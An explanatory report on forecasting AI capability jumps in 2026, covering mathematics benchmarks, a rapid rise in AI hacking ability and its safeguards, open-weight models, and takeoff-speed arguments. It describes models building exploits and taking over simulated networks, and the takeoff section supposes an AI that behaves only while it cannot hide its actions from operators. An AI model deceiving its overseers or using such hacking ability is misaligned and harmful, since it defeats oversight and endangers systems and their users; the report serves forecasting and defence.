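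If researchers know which component comes first, they can watch for it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings except for the random seed, and studied when they acquired an ability called induction. A model with this ability that has seen "Ada Lovelace" once predicts "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears. Induction depends on a simpler component that passes along information about the previous word. The models acquired induction in almost the same order as they formed this component (a rank correlation of 0.977). The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run.

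The component could also give a false alarm by forming in a model that never learns induction. Howe built an artificial language in which information about the previous word was useful in itself, then prevented ten models from learning induction. The component still formed in all ten. A stricter rule that also checked for other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms.

So far the method works only for small models and for abilities whose components researchers already understand. Nobody has identified the components of writing a new proof. Even if the same proportional lead held for a three-month training run at a large company, it would give about two weeks of warning, and only the company would see it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers could not yet tell whether new methods would make emergent abilities easier to forecast.

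### Fourteen months in mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and sometimes days. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems. Only a correct final answer earns a point, so a long solution with one serious mistake usually scores zero.

| When | Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
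| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% (revised test) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% (revised test) |

*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that most leading models were at zero when the first of these scores came out. The last two scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reports that the new model solved 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, or 97.6%.

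The broad average rose much less. Between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 to 162.5 in ten months, close to its usual rate of 14 points a year. In roughly the same period, the Tier 4 score rose from 13% to 88%, though the 13% came from a costlier version of GPT-5.

Some of that rise came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so 19 of the original 50 had errors. If all 19 had the wrong official answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old version. Scores from before and after the revision are not directly comparable.

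Another concern is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, which gives no sign that access helped.

Solutions to open problems followed quickly. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of the open problems in a separate Epoch AI collection. On August 1, 2026, with Astra still unreleased, OpenAI published the model's solutions to ten other open problems. The newsletter Generative AI reported that Henry Yuen, a computer scientist at Columbia, had solved half of one of these problems in 2016. A month before Astra solved the rest, he had tried GPT-5.5 on it and made no progress. OpenAI then announced that Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best earlier bound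 was 240.

Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

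Automatic checking is one reason an ability can appear early in mathematics. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of proving a theorem in one attempt. In 200 independent attempts, it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and Lean can identify the correct proof. A benchmark that allows one attempt would score the model at 0.5% and make the theorem seem too hard for it. Repeated attempts need not be expensive. Generative AI put the computing cost of solving the ten problems in August at about $2,000.

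### The signs beforehand

Progress on the easier FrontierMath problems was the earliest warning. Ordinary language models had solved fewer than 2% of them, but by April 2025 o4-mini was solving around 20%, according to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*. The people running the test responded by creating Tier 4, which they aimed beyond what models could do at the time. This is partly why its first scores were low.

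Another useful indicator was the share of problems that any model had solved, even once in many attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that in October 2025 this share was 57% for the easier tiers, while 32 attempts by GPT-5 had together solved 46%. For Tier 4, the share was 19% when the best single score was 13%. Occasional successes like these show which problems a slightly more reliable model will probably solve. But they revealed only the next few months of progress, and a year later the best model was solving nearly every problem.

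On an all-or-nothing test, extrapolating the odds (the ratio of problems solved to problems failed) makes more sense than extrapolating the percentage, and it would have given a better forecast here. At launch, o4-mini had solved three of 48 problems, odds of 1 to 15. About eight months later, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18, odds of 3 to 5, a ninefold improvement. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, the score would have reached about 90% by the end of 2026, while a straight line through the percentages gives 77%. The odds trend is crude, drawn through two points on a flawed test, and actual progress was still faster.

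By late summer there were more direct signs. In August, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. In early September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) described Anthropic employees asking Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. After a failed run they told it to "believe in yourself", and it coordinated about 60 copies to improve a related bound in a day and a half. This was ten weeks before Alpöge released the proof. It was notable that a model could improve a bound so quickly, but a better bound is weak evidence that a full proof is near, since mathematicians had been improving such bounds for generations.

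A forecaster who tracked individual companies' mathematics scores could easily have followed the wrong company. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that Claude models tended to be weaker at mathematics than expected from their overall ability, although the gap seemed to be narrowing.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasters predicted AI's overall 2025 score on FrontierMath well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that 421 people made predictions around the start of the year. Their median forecast for the best score at the end of the year was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. They were not a typical group, since most had worked on or studied AI and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

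Bettors did much worse on Tier 4. In February 2026, bettors on Manifold's play-money market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year at 4%. In May they still put it at 4%, with most of the probability on scores between 50% and 80%. A model passed 90% four months later. The bettors may have been partly right about the test as it then stood, because its errors could have made 90% unreachable. But the market's rules allowed for a revised version of similar difficulty.

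Expectations for the Millennium Prize Problems were also low:

- In July 2025 Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* gave a 31% chance.
- *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a survey of 339 experts, asked whether AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave 60% by 2040, and Bazir, in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, gives the figure for 2030 as 20%.
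- In June 2026 the median date on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, six months later than it had been the previous November.

The three questions had different conditions. The Metaculus question, which only 17 people had answered, required an AI working independently and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. It may remain open because Alpöge guided much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. The expert panel's question, which counted substantial help from AI, is the fairest comparison. A 20% chance by 2030 is roughly 5% a year, and the event came about a year after the survey.

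One unlikely event does not prove that a 5% estimate was unreasonable, but these forecasts fit a pattern of underestimation. Both experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had underestimated AI progress on three older benchmarks, including one in mathematics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

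Some people came closer. In early 2026, An predicted in *Forward looking* that AI systems would write research-level proofs better than the median professional mathematician by the end of the year. After the ten solutions in August, *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* discussed Alexander Gerko's prediction that mathematics would make 50 years of progress in two. Neither prediction mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, and picking out the accurate forecasts afterward makes the warning look clearer than it was.

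AI still cannot solve many problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026, and gave five models $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had almost completed Tier 4, solved 3%, half of o4-mini's score on Tier 4 in July 2025. This is good evidence that the problems were too hard for AI at that price in late summer 2026, but scores on Tier 4 rose from a similar level to nearly full marks in fourteen months.

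## Did the 2026 leap in AI hacking ability come with warning?

Public evidence that AI was rapidly getting better at hacking was available at least ten months before April 2026, when Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release to everyone. But the model was about seven months ahead of trend, so even defenders who had followed the evidence would have expected a model this capable to arrive later.

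Hacking usually takes two skills. An attacker has to find a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, and then build an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of it.

### The trend before April 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. Many of its tests are exercises in which a model must break into a small practice system and retrieve hidden text. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete the beginners' exercises. Until April 2025, no model could complete an expert one.

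The institute turned its results into a trend by calculating time horizons, as METR does for software, but at 80% reliability instead of 50%. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* publicly gave the same figure. In February 2026 the institute internally estimated a much shorter doubling time, 4.7 months, for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which explains that estimate, came out after two new models had already exceeded the trend it described.

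A 16-minute horizon grows to a little over four hours after four doublings, which take 32 months at the older rate but only 19 at the revised one. The revised rate was fairly well supported. Leaving out any one model gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's software results implied 4.2. The evidence was weakest for long tasks, because the institute had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more.

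Independent researchers had found a similar pace earlier. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes work from June 2025 that combined five benchmarks and found a doubling time of roughly five months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, later found a doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

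These studies found similar rates of growth in AI hacking ability but very different levels. Peters estimated that the best models of June 2025 could complete six-minute tasks half the time. Doubling every five months, that task length would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, but Lyptus estimated about three hours for that month's best models, a tenfold difference. A company that wanted to know when AI could attack its own systems needed to know the level as well as the growth rate.

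There were practical signs too. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy think tank's analysis, an AI model first found a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024, and through most of 2025 people reported such finds in single or double digits. In February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 in open-source software. In 2025, hackers backed by the Chinese state had also used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of a real operation.

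### The announcement

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Many of the partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks.

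The institute had tested the model before the announcement, and the model solved 73% of the expert exercises. The result was more striking on a longer test, in which a model had to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network the institute had built. The institute estimated that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, the best earlier model, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts. Six more steps on average thus raised the rate of complete success from zero to 30%, the same threshold effect as in other long tasks.

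The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

### How far ahead of trend was it?

Nobody published a good estimate of the size of the leap for about two months. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a cyber index, using a modified version of the method behind the ECI. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

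Someone who trusted the trend would have expected a model like Mythos Preview around November 2026, seven months later than it arrived. That lead is far too small for AI Impacts to have counted it as a large jump, but it was a long time for defenders.

Before Epoch AI's analysis, some skeptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests and had been released without disaster. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the institute's expert exercises and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

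Some of these comparisons used an early checkpoint, meaning a copy of Mythos Preview saved before the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. When the institute tested a newer checkpoint on its two simulated networks, the model did clearly better:

| Model | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
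| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

With only ten attempts, a gap this large in Mythos Preview's favor would occur almost a fifth of the time even if the newer checkpoint and GPT-5.5 were equally good at the first network. The second network makes luck a less likely explanation, because no other model had finished it.

Several of the tests were also saturated, meaning that the best models already scored too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them. For example, Stewart gives Mythos Preview a score of 165 on the cyber index and GPT-5.5 a score of 162. Under the ECI formula, with a slope of 0.21, they should score 99.5% and 99.0% on a test of difficulty 140, which looks like a tie, but 60% and 45% on a test of difficulty 163. Epoch AI could see the gap because new exploit-building tests, hard enough to challenge both models, had come out since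 April.

The institute had the same problem with its time horizons. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even under a tight token limit. The institute could tell that the model had exceeded the trend, but not by how much, or whether a faster trend had begun.

### Why the gain in finding flaws was unclear

The evidence for a leap is much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. In one of Anthropic's comparisons, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits for a version of the Firefox browser and Mythos Preview produced 181. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws, so it had to rely on the number of flaws that companies reported.

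Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities found was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's credits meant that companies were also spending far more on the search. The May figure is 3.6 times the baseline, and if plenty of flaws remained to be found, companies could have reached it by spending 3.6 times as much on a model no better than the last one.

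The simplest way to settle this would be to give the old and new models the same software and the same budget. The closest available comparison involved curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that several AI tools had reportedly scanned before. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This suggests those tools were already very good, but curl may have had so few flaws left that even a much better model would have found little.

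Firefox's security fixes are better evidence of a gain. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin estimated that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when it had a new system for finding flaws that ran on Opus 4.6. He attributed roughly 230 of April's fixes to Mythos Preview. He concluded that the new system and the new model had both made a large difference, although his comparison doesn't hold spending constant either.

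Mythos Preview may have helped defenders most by raising few false alarms, which both Cloudflare and curl's maintainers noticed. It was good at building exploits, so it could check whether a suspected flaw was real. With fewer mistaken reports to dismiss, engineers can spend more time fixing flaws.

### A leap or a neglected trend?

The institute counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, thought the shock might have a different explanation. He wrote that arguably "we were sleeping on AI and cyber earlier this year", and the announcement made people notice something that was already becoming true. He thought there was a 50% chance that people had overstated the model's abilities, and withdrew his April claim that it could break into almost any computer on Earth.

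He also thought the comparison with GPT-5.5 mattered less than skeptics supposed. If the two models were equally good, two companies had reached this level in the same month, and the ability was spreading faster than people had feared. The lack of visible disasters was weak evidence too, because safeguards might have been working, attackers might have been slow to change their methods, or most break-ins might not yet have been known.

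Both explanations are partly right. Mythos Preview was ahead of trend, but ordinary progress would probably have produced a similar model within the year. For a company deciding in January 2026 whether to replace its old systems, ignoring the trend was a bigger mistake than relying on it. The trend would have misled the company by about seven months, but without it the company had no reason to hurry. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) similarly describes Mythos Preview as continuing a long-term trend that the company had been warning about for some time.

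Progress also continued after April. By October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had both reached 171 on the cyber index, up from April's record of 165. If the leap had only brought forward seven months of ordinary progress, the record might have stayed at 165 until about November. Some scores on the index rest on only a few tests, but the leap looks more like the start of a faster period than a one-time jump.

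### From restricted access to general release

Fixing flaws soon became the slow part of the work. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. By May 22, six and a half weeks in, Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them to the maintainers of open-source projects, but only 97, about 6%, had a confirmed fix, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Some of the reports must have been very recent, so the share would have risen with time, but maintainers were clearly receiving reports faster than they could deal with them.

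On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards pass questions about cybersecurity to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), at least 95% of sessions in early data never triggered this switch, though the company expected to block some harmless requests at first. The safeguards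 let Anthropic release the model's other abilities widely while restricting its hacking ability. The US government then ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but by October Anthropic was offering newer versions of both.

### When anyone can download the model

Such safeguards work only while the developer controls access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. A company can therefore protect others by restricting its own model only until open-weight models catch up.

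In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, matched the best models of four months earlier on short exercises, but was almost seven months behind in the simulated networks, which require a long series of steps. In October, Epoch AI used its cyber index to estimate the delay at 6 to 7 months. By then the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, just below GPT-5.5 and five points below Mythos Preview.

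In the spring, IAPS predicted that Chinese models could match Opus 4.6 by September and Mythos Preview by November or sooner. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short exercises in June, earlier than predicted. Matching Mythos Preview could take longer than the usual delay because that model was so far ahead of the trend. The institute warned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the leaps of April.

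### The hardest network

In August, OpenAI warned that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level in its safety rules. A model reaches this level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The company confirmed the rating before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so the public had only a few weeks' warning. SecurityWeek reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, one of the tests still hard enough in June to separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 other challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

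The institute had meanwhile spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network. Unlike its earlier networks, this one contained no weak path for models to find, and it followed many of the usual rules for defending a company. On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, less than half of what GPT-6 Astra needed. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

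The institute got this result after switching off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, GPT-6 Astra had been available to the public, with its safeguards on, for at least two months before people learned that it could do this.

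### How long defenders had

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters' estimate of a five-month doubling, June 2025 | Announcement of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 10 months |
| The institute's estimate of eight months, November 2025 | Announcement of Mythos Preview | About 5 months |
| The institute's internal estimate of 4.7 months, February 2026 | Announcement of Mythos Preview | About 2 months |
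| Announcement of Mythos Preview | General release of Fable 5, with safeguards | 9 weeks |
| A closed model reaches some level of hacking ability | An open-weight model matches it | 4 to 7 months |
| First takeover of the weakly defended network, reported in April 2026 | Takeover of Zero Energy, reported in December 2026 | Just under 8 months |

Some defenders had much more time to prepare than others. Anthropic's first partners could search their own software for flaws with Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public had heard of it. A hospital or water company outside the program had to wait for its suppliers to fix their products and then install the updates. Many organizations are slow to install updates. In a survey cited by IAPS, only 15% of organizations running industrial equipment did so at least once a month.

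Publishing a fix can also put users at risk before they receive it, because attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, so even those who install every update immediately would have been exposed. This worked for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

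Attacks rose later than AI's hacking abilities did. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in late September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since then, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency blamed freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. It added that none of the weaknesses the attackers were exploiting was new, so the victims could have fixed them without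 a forecast of AI's abilities.

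## Would AI that speeds up its own development shorten the warning?

It would if AI's help with research grows faster than further progress gets harder. Each improvement would then take less time than the one before, and people who extrapolated from past progress would overestimate how much time they had. AI has probably begun to speed up the research. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025, mostly because of AI. Christiano and Yudkowsky had already argued about whether such a speedup would continue smoothly or end in a jump.

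### Does a weaker version come first?

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the technology itself. If many companies want the technology and the worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will build the worse version first. He therefore expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is excellent at it, and to have large effects of its own.

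Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output now grows by 3 to 4% a year, which doubles it in about twenty years. Doubling it in four would take growth of about 19% a year, which would be obvious. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still saw about a one-third chance of a fast takeoff.

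His argument depends on heavy investment. In a neglected field, one well-funded team can leap ahead, and he thought this had happened in 2016 when Google's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. Until then, individuals and small groups had written most of the best Go programs. He expected companies to be spending trillions of dollars on AI by the time it is close to transforming the world, so few large improvements would be left to find by surprise.

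When the two men debated this online in September 2021, Yudkowsky agreed that a weaker version always exists but doubted that it has to matter. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. An AI's behavior could also change abruptly. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything.

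He also thought laws and bureaucracy would keep weaker AI from showing up in economic statistics. An AI might design a vaccine in a day, but patients would still wait years for regulators to approve it. He therefore expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly, in which case Christiano's four-year doubling would never happen.

Christiano's best reply to the chimpanzee argument was that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability could increase suddenly as a side effect of other changes. Companies try to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. He also argued that if one system could improve itself enormously in a day, a system from years earlier could have done the same in a month, and would have got there first. And he asked why products don't go straight from nothing to $100 billion a year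 if prototypes can go straight from useless to world-changing.

Yudkowsky answered that regulation explains the missing products. He added that the difference between evolution and engineering suggests only that AI might develop more smoothly, not that it will. Human evolution shows that a fairly small change to a brain can produce much more general intelligence, so AI researchers might come across a similar change. They might also find it outside the projects that get most of the investment, just as the Wright brothers developed their airplane with a tiny share of the world's spending on transport.

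The history of large jumps gives each of them some support. Early airplanes were weaker versions of the ones that later crossed the Atlantic, and they had no effect on the record for crossing it, as Yudkowsky would expect. But they flew in public for years before the first crossing, so people had warning.

AI's commercial history so far seems to fit Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. In 2021, Christiano guessed that an AI coding assistant might start at less than $10 million a year in revenue and then double annually. Weaker AI has sold well before any transformation, but sales have grown much faster than that. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue tripled in three months in early 2026, which is an annual growth rate of 81 times. Yudkowsky's view also allows for profitable weaker systems, so their success doesn't settle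 what will happen at the decisive step.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano wanted to bet on his disagreement with Yudkowsky, but they struggled to find anything in the near future that they would predict differently. Yudkowsky said they would both forecast the next few years by extending straight lines. They finally found that their predictions differed on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the world's best school students try to solve six problems over two days.

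According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he gave an 8% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests.

An AI from Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in 2024. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level result from an experimental reasoning model. According to the company's description, quoted by Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind also reached gold that year. Both companies' models solved five of the six problems but failed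 on the last and hardest, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance didn't happen.

Yudkowsky had given the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, or 67% to 33%. That change is probably too large. Christiano said the forecast mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in AI for proving theorems, so the result didn't test his claim about heavily funded fields.

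He had also written that losing would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard (very abrupt) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He added that the changes would be smaller if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

### How progress can feed on itself

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a feedback loop in which early AIs, such as coding assistants, speed up AI research a little, later ones speed it up more, and eventually AIs do nearly all of it. The early stages therefore take slightly less time than people expect, and the late stages take much less.

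Whether progress accelerates depends on two quantities. One is how much faster research goes after AI ability doubles, and the other is how much more research the next doubling requires:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × (increase in research needed ÷ increase in research speed)

Suppose each doubling of ability makes research twice as fast, but the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research. Each doubling then takes 75% as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third a little under 7. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months, so something outside the model must slow progress before then. If research instead becomes 1.5 times as fast and the next doubling needs twice as much of it, each doubling takes a third longer than the last.

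The same arithmetic shows what Christiano's prediction requires. Suppose world output takes 15 years to double, and compare two rates of acceleration:

| Doubling | Years, if each takes 70% as long as the last | Years, if each takes 25% as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 15 | 15 |
| 2nd | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| 3rd | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| 4th | 5.1 | |
| 5th | 3.6 | |
| 6th | 2.5 | |
| 7th | 1.8 | |
| 8th | 1.2 | |
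| 9th | 0.9 | |

At 70%, about 5.5 years pass between the end of the first doubling that takes under four years and the start of the first that takes under one year. At 25%, the faster doubling starts as soon as the slower one ends.

If growth accelerates smoothly instead of in steps, the gap between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling is:

gap in years = (4r − 1) ÷ (1 − r)

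Here r is the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. The gap between the four-year doubling and the one-year doubling is six years when r is 0.7, two years when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 0.25. In this simple model, Christiano's prediction holds as long as r is at least 0.25. If r is lower, the one-year doubling begins before the four-year one has finished.

Even if Christiano is right, the economy may give little warning. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* models world output as human output plus AI output, with AI output tripling every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as humans do. Four years earlier, AI output is only about 1% of human output. If human output stays constant, total output grows by 2% in the first of those four years, by 7%, 20% and 50% in the next three, and by 100% in the year after. Output almost exactly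 doubles over the four years, as Christiano predicted, but growth in the first year looks ordinary.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using economic output to measure when powerful AI will arrive or how abruptly. The objection seems right when the aim is warning, because the feedback loop begins in AI research and should show up in the speed of that research before it shows up in the economy.

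### Earlier accelerations in the world economy

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson, some of whose arguments Christiano took up, fitted three modes of growth to a rough series of world output covering two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it was heading toward doubling every 6.3 years under industry. Each new mode was roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Another change of that size would bring a doubling time of one to two weeks.

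Two changes are a tiny sample, and the figures for early periods are largely guesswork. Industry has also not reached the six-year pace, since output still takes about twenty years to double.

Growth can speed up enormously and still satisfy Christiano's condition if the change is gradual enough. A sudden switch from doubling every 909 years to doubling every 6.3 years would be far below the 25% limit. But industry began as a small part of a farming economy, and world growth rose through intermediate rates for more than a century.

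In a note for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo looked for times when the world economy doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. In the one case that came close, output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. But it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then fallen, so part of the later growth was probably recovery. Such old records are too coarse to show whether a change that took a few years would give any warning.

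### What METR found at Anthropic

Better measurements of AI research are now available. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

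The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with that between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the earlier period came after the first reasoning models, so progress was already fast.

| Estimate | Progress since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
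| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison misleading.

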